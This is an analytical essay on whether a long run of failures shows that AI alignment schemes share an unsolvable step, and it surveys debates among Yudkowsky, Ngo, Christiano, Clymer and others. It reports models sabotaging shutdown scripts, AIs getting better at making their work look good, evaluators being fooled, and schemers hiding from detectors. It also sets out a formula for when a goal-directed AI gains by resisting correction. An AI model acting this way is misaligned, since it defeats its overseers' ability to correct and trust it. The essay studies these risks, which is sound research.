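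Counting effort instead of years can also change the estimate a lot. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8% when he counted researcher-years and to 15% when he counted computing power, because he expected both to grow quickly. He also considered starting the count in 5000 BC, on the suggestion that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year since then counts equally, the 4% falls to about 0.2%. When he instead weighted each year by the technological progress it brought, all the years before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the estimate was about 3%.

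The record of attempts may not be representative either. Inventors who give up early seldom publish, so the record can omit many failures. A list of unsolved problems omits successes instead, because a problem leaves the list when somebody solves it. Davidson's list of eleven research efforts, which took a median of 75 years, included only successes. He tried to correct for this by using a lower chance of success than the list suggested.

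We don't know how hard some problems are, even to within a factor of ten. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading our beliefs about the difficulty fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale. Suppose the effort a problem needs is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10 units, between 10 and 100, and so on up to a million. After ten units without success, the next unit has about a 1 in 120 chance of solving the problem. After a thousand units without success, the chance is about 1 in 7,000.

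The chance that *doubling* the effort will solve the problem does not fall this way. It is 6% after ten units and 10% after a thousand, and it rises because the example assumes that a million units would certainly be enough. Cotton-Barratt concludes that the expected benefit of work on such problems often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. So even if a long run of failures is a good reason to expect little from one more attempt, it may not be a good reason to abandon a research programme that is about to double in size.

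### The no alternatives argument

Physicists sometimes trust a theory more because they have looked hard for a rival and failed to find one. From the 1980s, many were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find a Higgs particle, because they knew of no other mechanism that fitted the data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked in *The No Alternatives Argument* whether this kind of reasoning can be valid.

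Their argument uses the unknown number of rivals that fit the existing data and satisfy the same theoretical constraints. It makes five assumptions:

1. If we already knew the number of rivals, the failure to find one would tell us nothing more about whether the theory is right.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of rivals.
3. More rivals never make it more likely that scientists will find none, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
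4. More rivals never make it more likely that the theory is right.
5. We are unsure how many rivals there are, and for at least two of the possible numbers, the smaller one makes it strictly more likely both that scientists will find no rival and that the theory is right.

By "right", they mean consistent with all past and future observations. Let yₖ be the probability that there are k rivals, tₖ the probability that the theory is then right, and fₖ the probability that scientists then find no rival, averaged over levels of difficulty. A few lines of algebra give

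P(right and none found) − P(right) × P(none found) = sum over all i < k of yᵢ × yₖ × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢ − fₖ)

The third and fourth assumptions mean that no term is negative, and the fifth means that at least one is positive. Finding no rival therefore raises the probability that the theory is right. The result also holds if the number of rivals might be infinite, provided we aren't certain that it is.

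The theorem doesn't determine how large the increase is. Suppose a physicist thinks a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or five. She gives it a 90% chance of being right if it has no rivals and a 20% chance if it has five, which makes 55% overall. If five rivals exist, there is a 40% chance that scientists will miss them all. When they find none, the theory's chance of being right rises to 70%.

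Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that the problem is so hard that today's scientists would miss all five rivals. Finding none then raises the theory's chance only to 61%. It raises the chance that the problem is too hard by more, from 50% to 59%. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is a competing explanation and can gain more support than the theory.

*A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) later proved a more general version of the theorem, without the second assumption. Van Basshuysen (2015), in an "empiricist note", argued that the proof begs the question, because it can persuade only people who already accept that theories can gain support without empirical tests. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that the effect is significant only if we choose implausible probabilities for the number of rival theories.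 Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

The words "successful research field" matter because, as *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) accepts, nobody can show the argument to be significant by itself. The argument becomes significant when the field has a track record. If earlier theories in the field also lacked known rivals and later passed their tests, we have some reason to think that physicists in that field do not miss many rivals.

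### From rival theories to working methods

We can adapt the argument from "no rival theory found" to "no working method found". In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) reverse the fourth assumption and prove that failing to find a good argument *for* a claim lowers its probability. If we count working methods instead of good arguments, the same algebra shows that failing to find a working method lowers the probability that any exist.

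But the first assumption no longer holds if the claim is that the next attempt will succeed. An attempt's success depends on how hard the problem is for the people attempting it, while a theory of physics is right or wrong regardless of how clever physicists are. Even if we knew that exactly five working methods exist, twenty failures to find one would suggest that they are hard to find and that the twenty-first attempt will fail too.

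If working methods are hard to find, the next attempt will probably fail even if one exists. But that difficulty also weakens the case that no method exists, because it offers another explanation for the past failures. The same record of failures is therefore stronger evidence that the next attempt will fail than that no method exists.

A lack of alternatives also doesn't make a proposed method more likely to work in the way that it makes a theory more likely to be true. When a theory has fewer rivals, there is a better chance that scientists have already found the right one, but there may be no method that works.

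Eva and Hartmann also discuss the objection that their argument can be used to support either side. People who point out that nobody has found an argument for a claim may ignore that nobody has found one against it either. Critics of a research goal should likewise admit that nobody has proved it impossible, if that is the case. But the two failures are rarely equally strong evidence. Their strength depends on how likely someone would have been to find a working method by now if one existed, and how likely someone would have been to find a proof of impossibility if there were one.

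### Three long runs of failure

Ancient Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. Nobody found one, but it took until 1837 for Pierre Wantzel to prove that there is none. With these tools, each step solves an equation no harder than a quadratic. The degree of a number is the lowest power that an equation with whole-number coefficients needs to have it as a solution, and repeated steps produce only numbers whose degree is a power of 2. But trisecting an angle of 60° requires the cosine of 20°, which solves

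8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

and has degree 3. A common obstacle had defeated every attempt, however ingenious. It came from the restriction on tools, and the Greeks already knew how to trisect any angle with a *marked* ruler.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof in about 1637. In 1847, Gabriel Lamé announced a proof that assumed certain generalized whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, which Ernst Kummer had already shown to be false. Having identified the fault, Kummer found a way around it for many values of n, though not all. In the 1980s, mathematicians connected the theorem to a conjecture about elliptic curves, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor, after finding a gap in his first version. Most of the earlier failures were poor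 evidence about Wiles's chances, because they didn't use the connection to elliptic curves.

People who tried to build flying machines had an advantage over the geometers and Fermat's followers, because birds showed that something heavier than air could fly. By 1903 they also had lighter engines and years of data from gliders. Samuel Langley's aircraft crashed into the Potomac on launch on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. After the first crash, a *New York Times* editorial guessed that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew nine days after the second crash. They had concentrated on controlling an aircraft in flight, and had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel when the published data seemed unreliable. Langley's failures came mostly from his own design and launching gear, so they were weak evidence about whether the Wrights would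 succeed.

In 1800, nobody could have told these problems apart by counting failures or by looking for partial successes. Mathematicians had proved Fermat's theorem for n = 3 and n = 4, and geometers could trisect some angles, including a right angle. Asking whether each problem allowed new tools would have been more useful. The rules of trisection fixed the tools, but a proof of Fermat's theorem could use any valid mathematics and an aircraft could use any engine.

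Three famous cases don't show how often long runs of failure end in success. Davidson cites a better source for mathematics, a study of notable conjectures by the research group AI Impacts, which didn't deliberately select hard ones. It found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. At that rate, about 12% of conjectures would stay unsolved for 357 years, as Fermat's did. Such a long wait is unusual, but it would not by itself show that a conjecture can't be proved.

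### Updating before the evidence arrives

If we can foresee further failures, should we already be more pessimistic? The answer follows from the rule that the probabilities of different outcomes must add up. For a claim H and a test whose result is either E or not E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The principle of *conservation of expected evidence* requires our credence before the test to equal the average of our possible credences after it, weighted by how likely we think each result is.

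After the twenty independent failures in the earlier example, our credence in a common obstacle is 67%. The next attempt will probably fail, which would raise our credence to about 70%, but it has a 3% chance of succeeding, which would cut our credence to zero. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 67%. We can therefore predict that our credence will probably rise without having any reason to raise it now, because the small chance of a drop to zero offsets the likely small increase.

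Our present credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences we expect to have later. A person who is 50% sure of a claim but expects to be 80% sure, on average, after reading a book about it should already be 80% sure. This applies only to changes of mind that the person would regard as a correct response to evidence, so knowing that a skilled salesman could persuade us is no reason to believe him in advance.

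Yudkowsky appealed to this idea in the debate with Ngo. He had suggested that Ngo would understand expected utility, the theory of weighing outcomes by their probability and value, only after doing exercises in how to extract money from agents whose choices seemed to violate it. Yudkowsky said that if someone told him this, he would see how the exercises would change his mind and "just make that update now without the homework". He complained that other people insist on learning such things firsthand and are then surprised, for example when a breakthrough makes AI seem less than a hundred years away.

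He is right if the person can foresee how the exercises will turn out. But a teacher's prediction that they will convince a student isn't the student's prediction. Suppose a student is 50% sure of the theory and expects the exercises to leave her either 90% or 10% sure. To be consistent, she must think these outcomes equally likely. If her teacher's confidence persuades her that the first has a 70% chance, her credence should rise immediately to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. She has no reason to go straight to 90%, and the exercises are still worth doing because they might take her to 10%.

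A prediction about which way the unknown will shift an outcome also needs an argument. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky's early work had relied too much on one powerful abstraction, AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that the real world is messier than such abstractions. Yudkowsky replied that we can infer very little from messiness unless we can say which way it will shift things. He agreed that another surprising revolution in AI might come before AGI, but he compared expecting it to bring some particular benefit to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball was a 37.

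Ngo did give a reason why a surprise would favour optimism. Yudkowsky's argument leads to extinction only if nothing else makes its abstractions much less relevant, and a surprising revolution would make that premise harder to believe, even if nobody could predict the revolution. Like Ord and colleagues' formula for arguments that may be unsound, this reasoning doesn't always favour optimism, since a surprise could just as easily undermine an argument that a scheme will work. The two sides would have to agree on which conclusion needs more things to go as expected before a surprise could count in either side's favour.

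## The argument that alignment schemes share an unsolved step

Yudkowsky thinks that alignment schemes fail for a common reason, much as every reactionless drive has to break conservation of momentum somewhere. When he drafted his cat-belling essay in 2021, he tried to explain what the hard steps are for AI. He gave up after several attempts and posted a bare list instead, so readers have to piece the argument together from the essay, the list and his replies to critics. It runs roughly as follows:

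1. An alignment scheme must at some point rely on an AI powerful enough to do irreversible harm.
2. Its makers can't safely test what that AI does when it has a real opportunity to do harm.
3. They can't reliably judge its work by inspecting it, because they need it for work that is beyond them.
4. The scheme therefore needs another way to secure good behaviour, and nobody knows of one.
5. A scheme that doesn't explain how it does this will fail, so a critic can set it aside without reading the rest.

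The claim that nobody knows of another way describes the present state of research. It can't count against a scheme whose author claims to have found one, so a critic has to read at least the part that describes it. If the author never mentions the problem, that silence is evidence against the scheme. Suppose that 5% of schemes solve the problem, that 90% of the authors who have solved it say so at the start, and that 10% of the others wrongly say so too. Silence then lowers the chance that a scheme contains a solution from 5% to 0.6%, which is a good reason to read something else first. But a solution may consist of many small steps, like the evolution of humans, and its author may be unable to state it briefly. If 60% of successful authors would be silent, the chance falls only to 3.4%.

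Some schemes try to avoid relying on a dangerous AI by getting enough useful work out of a weaker one. In the 2021 dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's example of a task that needs a powerful AI was to make two strawberries identical down to their cells and put them on a plate. He expected the first AI that could do this to be able to end the world, because it would have to invent a whole field of engineering without detailed simulations that take little compute. But he admitted that it is hard to tell how much ability a task requires. Go has simple, fully known rules, yet in 2014 he did not foresee that a program would beat the best players in 2016. His view that no safe AI could do enough therefore depends on an uncertain judgement about how much ability the work requires.

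### Plans that leave out the hard part

Soares made a related complaint in a 2022 essay, that various research plans miss the hard bits of alignment. He thinks the hardest bit is that an AI's abilities may at some point carry over to many new situations while its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants. The intelligence it produced also works for building rockets, but people's motives did not stay tied to leaving descendants, and many use contraception.

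Soares reviewed several well-known plans, such as making AIs truthful or extracting what they know, and asked how well each would work if abilities leapt ahead like this. He thought most of them did not address the problem. A plan that doesn't address it can still be useful alongside one that does, so his criticism applies more to a field in which nearly everyone ignores the problem than to any single plan.

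Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in 2026, explaining that he had written it when people still invented their own schemes. Now, he wrote, they say they will ask Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, to solve the problem. He divides this plan into two halves. Developers first make AIs more capable, and they can check capability easily and train for it automatically. They then use those AIs to align later ones, but he knows of no public proposal for checking whether the AIs' answers are honest or correct. He compares this second half to the heat exchanger in the machine that the Feynmans examined. That machine would not have run at all, but he expects this plan to fail later, like an aeroplane that takes off and cannot land.

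A developer can test a program by running it, and a computer can check every line of a formal proof. No such check exists for the statement "the next model will be safe", which either an honest or a dishonest AI might write.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concentrates on the possibility that even an honest AI might be wrong. An automated research programme would ultimately have to estimate how likely the next AI is to be *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. Researchers can't measure this by giving an advanced AI a chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes such as honesty. Somebody then has to judge whether the substitutes are good enough and whether the research is thorough enough, and human judgement of such questions is systematically flawed. According to the paper, this difficulty remains even if none of the AIs doing the research is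 scheming.

Current systems show some of this gap. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that are improving faster at making their work look good than at the work itself, especially where checking is hard. Redwood Research has also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that its Astra model does consistently worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capabilities tasks. Developers may simply have trained their models more on tasks that a computer can grade, which could explain both findings without ill will on the AI's part.

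### Looking for the law

Sceptics could ask Mr. L which part of his drive violated conservation of momentum. A reader of the cat-belling essay asked what the equivalent law was for alignment. The closest thing the reader knew of was a "handwavy" argument about systems that pursue outcomes. The reader found it intuitively compelling but much less well defined than the laws of thermodynamics, and wrote that people should rely on it much less until somebody makes it precise.

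One version of that argument is that goal-directed systems resist correction. Suppose an AI's present goal gives a value of V to the future it expects if people leave it alone, and a lower value of W to the future it expects if they change its goal. If they will change it with probability p, and the AI can prevent this at a cost of c, it does better by its present goal to prevent it whenever

p × (V − W) > c

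With V = 100, W = 20 and p = 0.5, resisting is worthwhile if it sacrifices less than 40 in value. This is a theorem, but only about an AI that maximizes a fixed goal and places no value on being open to correction.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that a different goal can reverse the result. Suppose an AI's goal is to do whatever a person wants, and, given its information, an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to that person. Acting without permission is worth 0 on average, and so is switching itself off. If the AI lets the person decide, and the person allows the action only when it is good, the average is 5. More generally, if U is the action's uncertain value to the person, deferring to someone who judges perfectly is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than 0 or the average of U. So the AI never does worse on average by deferring to such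 a person. But it gains nothing by deferring once it is certain of U, and it may lose if the person makes mistakes.

Which kind of goal a trained AI will have is an empirical question. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish their tasks. This shows that models can resist shutdown, though they may have put the task first because their instructions seemed to ask for it.

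Another candidate is that behaviour learned in safe conditions need not carry over to dangerous ones. In its weakest form this is also a theorem. If a function f gives the right answer in tests x₁ to xₙ, then

g(x) = f(x) + c × (x − x₁) × … × (x − xₙ)

gives the same answers in every test, and by choosing c we can make it differ from f by any amount at any other point. So no finite set of tests can, by itself, establish how a system will behave elsewhere. But this is equally true of bridges and vaccines. To predict that good behaviour *will not* carry over, a critic needs to know which of the many possible functions training tends to produce.

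The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video-game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. That year, OpenAI also found that a model trained to follow instructions mostly in English followed some in other languages. Soares's stronger claim, that abilities carry over further than good behaviour, is an intuition based largely on the single case of human evolution.

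Evaluators can also be fooled. If they rate an honest answer and a misleading one equally, training on their ratings can't favour the honest one. This is true almost by definition, but how often evaluators are fooled is an empirical question. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that after a model was trained on human ratings, its wrong answers persuaded evaluators more often, although the model was no more likely to be right. The evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer. Evaluators can also study how an AI works instead of what it produces, much as we might trust a physicist's training when we can't follow the physics. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for a superintelligence.

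Unlike conservation of momentum, none of these candidates rules out every design. Each shows one way a scheme can fail, but whether it fails that way depends on what training produces.

### Ngo's demand for predictions

Yudkowsky draws on expected utility theory to argue that capable AIs will be goal-directed. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can offer them three swaps that leave them with the drink they started with and three pence less. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it gave every outcome a value, weighted each value by its probability and chose the option with the highest total. Yudkowsky concludes that any mind that is good at achieving outcomes will do something like this, even if it never thinks in those terms.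 The theorem doesn't show which outcomes such a mind will value or whether training will produce one.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme, since evolution shaped people to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. When Ngo repeated that he wanted predictions, Yudkowsky replied that the theory's deep predictions seldom impress anyone, because people had already made shallow versions of them using common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, but a sceptic can dismiss this as obvious. Expected utility theory likewise predicts that people will look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks the first.

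Ngo accepted that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But he said it is easy to overestimate how well an elegant theory fits them, and that people smarter than him or Yudkowsky had done so. He thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places, as probability theory had been with the central limit theorem, which explains why the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by this standard he could claim credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility. He thought that would be too easy, and not very relevant to what happens inside an AGI.

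Yudkowsky's main defence was that we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and human beings. He argued that we can either reason carefully about what a theory implies for them, even though we already know the facts, or claim to be modest while quietly relying on some other theory. He did offer one prediction, which nobody could check at the time. He predicted that if developers train an AI until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to value outcomes, judge how likely different paths are to lead to them, and divide its resources between competing plans accordingly.

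Yudkowsky said that "if this was a matter of thermodynamics", there would be no debate, because he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine. Without detailed predictions that had come true, he would say only that "it sure looks like X" and watch for a miracle. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who works out roughly which way is north and should start walking, but not as confidently as someone with a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so weaknesses in the theory that implies they are lost were relevant.

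This concession weakens the case for rejecting schemes without reading them. A theory can be good enough to act on but not good enough to reject a design the way physicists reject perpetual motion. Yudkowsky still put the chance that a miracle would save humanity below 10%, in large part because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one.

One reader of the dialogue proposed testing the theory with an advance prediction about bacteria. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into B and B back into A, but doing both at once would waste energy. If bacteria use their resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign every substance, including those that carry energy, a value such that cells suppress any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. An exception with no hidden benefit to the cell would be strong evidence against the theory, but a success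 would be weaker evidence about AI, because natural selection has had billions of years to remove waste from bacteria.

Another reader compared the barriers to proving that P differs from NP with Yudkowsky's ability to see at a glance that a scheme will fail. Mathematicians can use relativization to reject a whole family of proofs because Baker, Gill and Solovay stated the barrier exactly and proved it. If Yudkowsky made his grounds equally explicit, others could test them. The reader accepted that this might be very hard.

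Someone else replied that critics should not expect a shortcut, and should instead find a specific difference between AGI and what the theory assumes, then show that this difference undermines the conclusion. That is fair to ask of a critic who says the theory is false, but Ngo was asking how well supported the theory is.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) renewed the complaint about missing evidence. A reader answered that Yudkowsky had long ago criticized people who insist on one kind of evidence and ignore the argument. Pessimists can also point out that today's mostly obedient models fit a prediction in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that AIs would behave better as they became more capable until they were strong enough to turn on people. But optimists expected obedient models too, so this evidence barely favors either view.

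### What undecidability theorems rule out

A proof that alignment is impossible would rule out every scheme without anyone having to read them. The best-known attempts at such a proof use Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

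Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever does something harmful. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M in isolation, ignores its output, and does something harmful if and only if M finishes. Checking the new program for harm would then determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

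Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2021 to argue that no procedure could contain every possible superintelligence. In 2025, Gabriel de Melo and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to alignment and concluded that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a non-trivial standard. That same year, Aran Nayebi proved that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI, after an attacker has modified it, will ever stop accepting correction.

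The words "every" and "arbitrary" are essential. Compare two claims:

- For every checker, there is a program that it fails to judge correctly.
- There is a program that every checker fails to judge correctly.

The theorems prove the first claim, but the second is false. Any particular program either is or isn't harmful, so there exists a checker that just outputs the right answer for that program, even if we don't know which answer is right. The theorems therefore don't show that the particular system we build is impossible to check.

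Developers can also design a program so that they can prove what it does. A team in Australia did this with the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, and proved in 2009 that it does what its specification says. A checker can also reject any program it can't analyse, which rules out some safe programs but lets no harmful ones through.

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to them. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs without outside input for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will go on forever. So in principle we can decide whether it will finish by running it that long. For a gigabyte of memory, though, n is about 8 billion, so the amount of work prevents us from checking a large AI in practice.

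The 2025 results include such ways out. De Melo and colleagues recommend building AIs from components proved to be aligned and ensuring that the AIs always halt. Nayebi shows that safety becomes checkable if the question covers only a limited period. Neither helps much with a scheme that uses a large neural network, because nobody has built one of today's leading models from proven components or proved that one is safe.

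Nayebi also proved a lower bound on how much communication people and AIs need to agree on a set of objectives. When the number of objectives or participants is large enough, extra computing power cannot remove this requirement. He concludes that developers should choose a smaller set of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

Worst-case proofs can also mislead by ignoring the structure of real problems. *Counting arguments and AI* discusses Iris van Rooij and colleagues' (2024) claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They calculated that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. The reply is that behaviours resemble one another, so a system can learn about many situations from a few. Similarly, a proof that alignment is intractable would have to apply to the goals that training tends to produce,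 not just to goals chosen at random.

*Designing for perpetual control* compares keeping control of AI forever with perpetual motion. The comparison involves a machine and something fragile, perhaps all the humans on Earth, that depends on conditions the machine does not need. This is a reason to worry about very long periods. But physicists can measure energy and show that every process conserves it. An equivalent proof about control would need a quantity that researchers could track in the same way.

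### The case for the critics

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, hopes to hand alignment research over to AIs that are more capable than the researchers they replace and at least as trustworthy. In *Training AI to do alignment research*, he suggests training an AI only on data up to 2020 and checking whether it can discover later research results. He thinks people should defer to the AI if its conclusions are better than the ones they would otherwise reach. The test would be a good one of the AI's judgement, but a dishonest AI could also pass it.

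In a discussion of another essay by Clymer, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. He said that when a long paper doesn't explain this at the start, he suspects its author has designed the equivalent of a perpetual-motion machine too complicated to keep track of.

A commenter called Noosphere objected to the comparison, arguing that nothing blocks the use of AI for safety research in the way that thermodynamics blocks perpetual motion, and that the evidence for thermodynamics is stronger by "billions or trillions of bits". One bit of evidence is a likelihood ratio of 2, so 20 bits already give a ratio of about a million to one, and the exact figure hardly matters. Noosphere also quoted Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who had called it "completely ridiculous" to equate speculation about AI with the evidence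 for thermodynamics.

Yudkowsky replied that he was asking for the plan, not claiming that it was "against thermodynamics to get behaviors you don't know how to verify". He agreed that a textbook from the future, full of simple tricks that work, would let people build such an AI, so he does not think alignment is impossible in principle. Another reader suggested that plans for a nuclear reactor were a better comparison, since reactors are hard but possible to build.

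Clymer's own answer was a chain of AIs. An AI that faithfully imitates Yudkowsky working for three months would create one that imitates him working for six months, and each later AI would double the time again. Twelve doublings would give about a thousand years of work. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the AI's good intentions, given that the earlier ones did, the whole chain has a 54% chance of preserving them. At 99% per handover, the chance is 89%. Clymer expects well-intentioned AIs to look for small faults and correct them, which could make later handovers safer.

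Yudkowsky thought that even the first imitation would be dangerous, because a mind able to imitate him would start to reflect on itself. Clymer accepted that this might happen by default, and said that preventing it was most of the work left for humans. So he agreed that his plan has a hard step, but he thought that step was finding out whether an AI of roughly human ability is faking good behaviour, a much smaller problem than judging a superintelligence.

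Other commenters doubted that researchers could make progress even on this, because an AI trained not to show signs of scheming may just learn to hide them. One reply was to use the signs only to choose between training methods. Suppose that 10 out of 100 methods produce an honest AI and 90 produce a schemer, and that a detector catches 80% of schemers and never flags an honest AI. If researchers discard every flagged method, 10 honest AIs and 18 schemers remain, so the honest share rises from 10% to 36%. A second, independent detector would raise it to 74%, but one with the same blind spots would add nothing.

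Other researchers who take the problem seriously are also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that there is "a real shot" at automating this research safely, though he finds failure plausible too. He hopes to automate experimental research first and use it to help automate conceptual research. In *How do we more safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt would defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability required. He adds that these AIs must not only avoid scheming but also reason well about confusing questions with little feedback.

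In 2023, Pope criticized the comparison with evolution in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Evolution shaped the brain's reward system, but each person's tastes develop through experience during their lifetime. People learn to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Pope's lesson for developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". A reader pointed out that this assumes developers want an aligned AI. It also assumes they can recognize a bad action, which Yudkowsky doubts.

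Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AIs on human ratings, replied to Yudkowsky's list in 2022. He agreed with much of it, including that a scheme has to work on the first critical try, but thought researchers could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. He expected AIs to speed up research before they could overpower humanity, and thought people can often evaluate research they could not have produced. He also thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders deliberately select for the traits they want. Overall, he thought Yudkowsky was much more confident in his conclusions than his arguments justified.

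People also often solve hard problems by avoiding the hard part, as one reader of the cat-belling essay observed. For example, if P differs from NP, no fast method can find the shortest route through every possible set of cities. Yet in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points, and a delivery company can usually manage with a route that is slightly longer than necessary. The reader accepted that alignment is less forgiving, because a scheme that usually works may not be good enough when the first serious failure could kill everyone. That is a reason to demand a more reliable way around the hard part, but it doesn't show that none exists.

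## One scheme examined: debate between AI systems

People can't reliably judge an AI's work when the work is beyond them, so one alignment scheme has a second AI point out the faults. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AIs on a game with these rules:

1. Two AIs receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
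3. A person reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most useful true things.
4. One AI's gain is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

In their example, someone asks two AIs, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't need to compare everything about the two places, because each AI has an incentive to raise whatever would change the decision.

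The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, a lying AI will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, and honesty is the winning strategy. Irving and his co-authors say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

### How a weak judge could check a strong debater

The proposal draws an analogy with complexity classes. A judge who answers questions unaided can handle problems in P, which are quick to solve. A judge who checks an AI's solutions can handle problems in NP, and one who watches two perfect debaters can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

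Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than there really are. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, she is claiming 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many, and Bob picks that half. Alice then divides that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and one primality test, instead of a million tests. This works because of an invariant: if a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so Alice can't remove her error by choosing how to split the total.

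The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last question right. Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy for debates with human judges. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AIs competed to convince it. They also note that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

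### Yudkowsky's question about coin flips

Yudkowsky and Irving, who now leads the alignment research organization Resolution, discussed debate in public at the 2026 ILIAD conference, a meeting in Berkeley on mathematical approaches to alignment. According to *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky asked Irving to suppose that the judges were all random coin flips, in which case debate would clearly fail. He then asked what property the judges must have that coin flips lack, other than being statistically unbiased. Yudkowsky reports that Irving called this a good question and said he might need to get back to him. Yudkowsky wrote this before the video of the discussion was online, and Irving doesn't appear to have published his own account, so we have only Yudkowsky's side of the exchange.

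Judging debates by coin flip fails because the verdict doesn't depend on what the debaters say. An honest AI and a lying one each win half the time, so training doesn't favour either, whatever the rules about turns or cross-examination.

A reader of the essay answered that the judges' verdicts have to correlate with the truth. If each judge independently picks the right side 60% of the time, the majority of 101 judges will be right 98% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, extra judges don't help. If the question is misleading and each is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right 2% of the time.

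So a majority of judges is reliable only on questions that each judge is more likely than not to get right. Yudkowsky would presumably call such judges unbiased. He objects that debate requires breaking arguments into steps on which judges make only random errors, but people tend to make the same errors as each other.

### Why more judges don't cure a shared error

Yudkowsky asks why debate couldn't also find the length of the Emperor of China's nose from judges who have never seen him. He is alluding to an example by the physicist Edwin Jaynes about the Emperor's height. In it, each of a billion people can guess the height to within a metre. Under the usual rule for averages, their average guess would be accurate to 1 metre divided by the square root of a billion, or 0.03 millimetres, even if none of them knew anything about him.

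The rule fails because it ignores errors that people share. Suppose every guess is off by a common bias b plus an individual error, and that the individual errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The average of n guesses is then off by b plus the average of the individual errors, which has a variance of s²/n. Since the individual errors average zero, the expected squared error is b² + s²/n, and

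root-mean-square error = √(b² + s²/n)

The error never falls below b, however large n is. If people imagine emperors as 10 cm taller than they are, and their guesses vary by a metre, averaging a hundred guesses gives an error of about 14 cm. Ten thousand guesses reduce it to 10.05 cm, and a billion leave it at 10 cm. For the same reason, adding reviewers doesn't help if they have the same blind spots.

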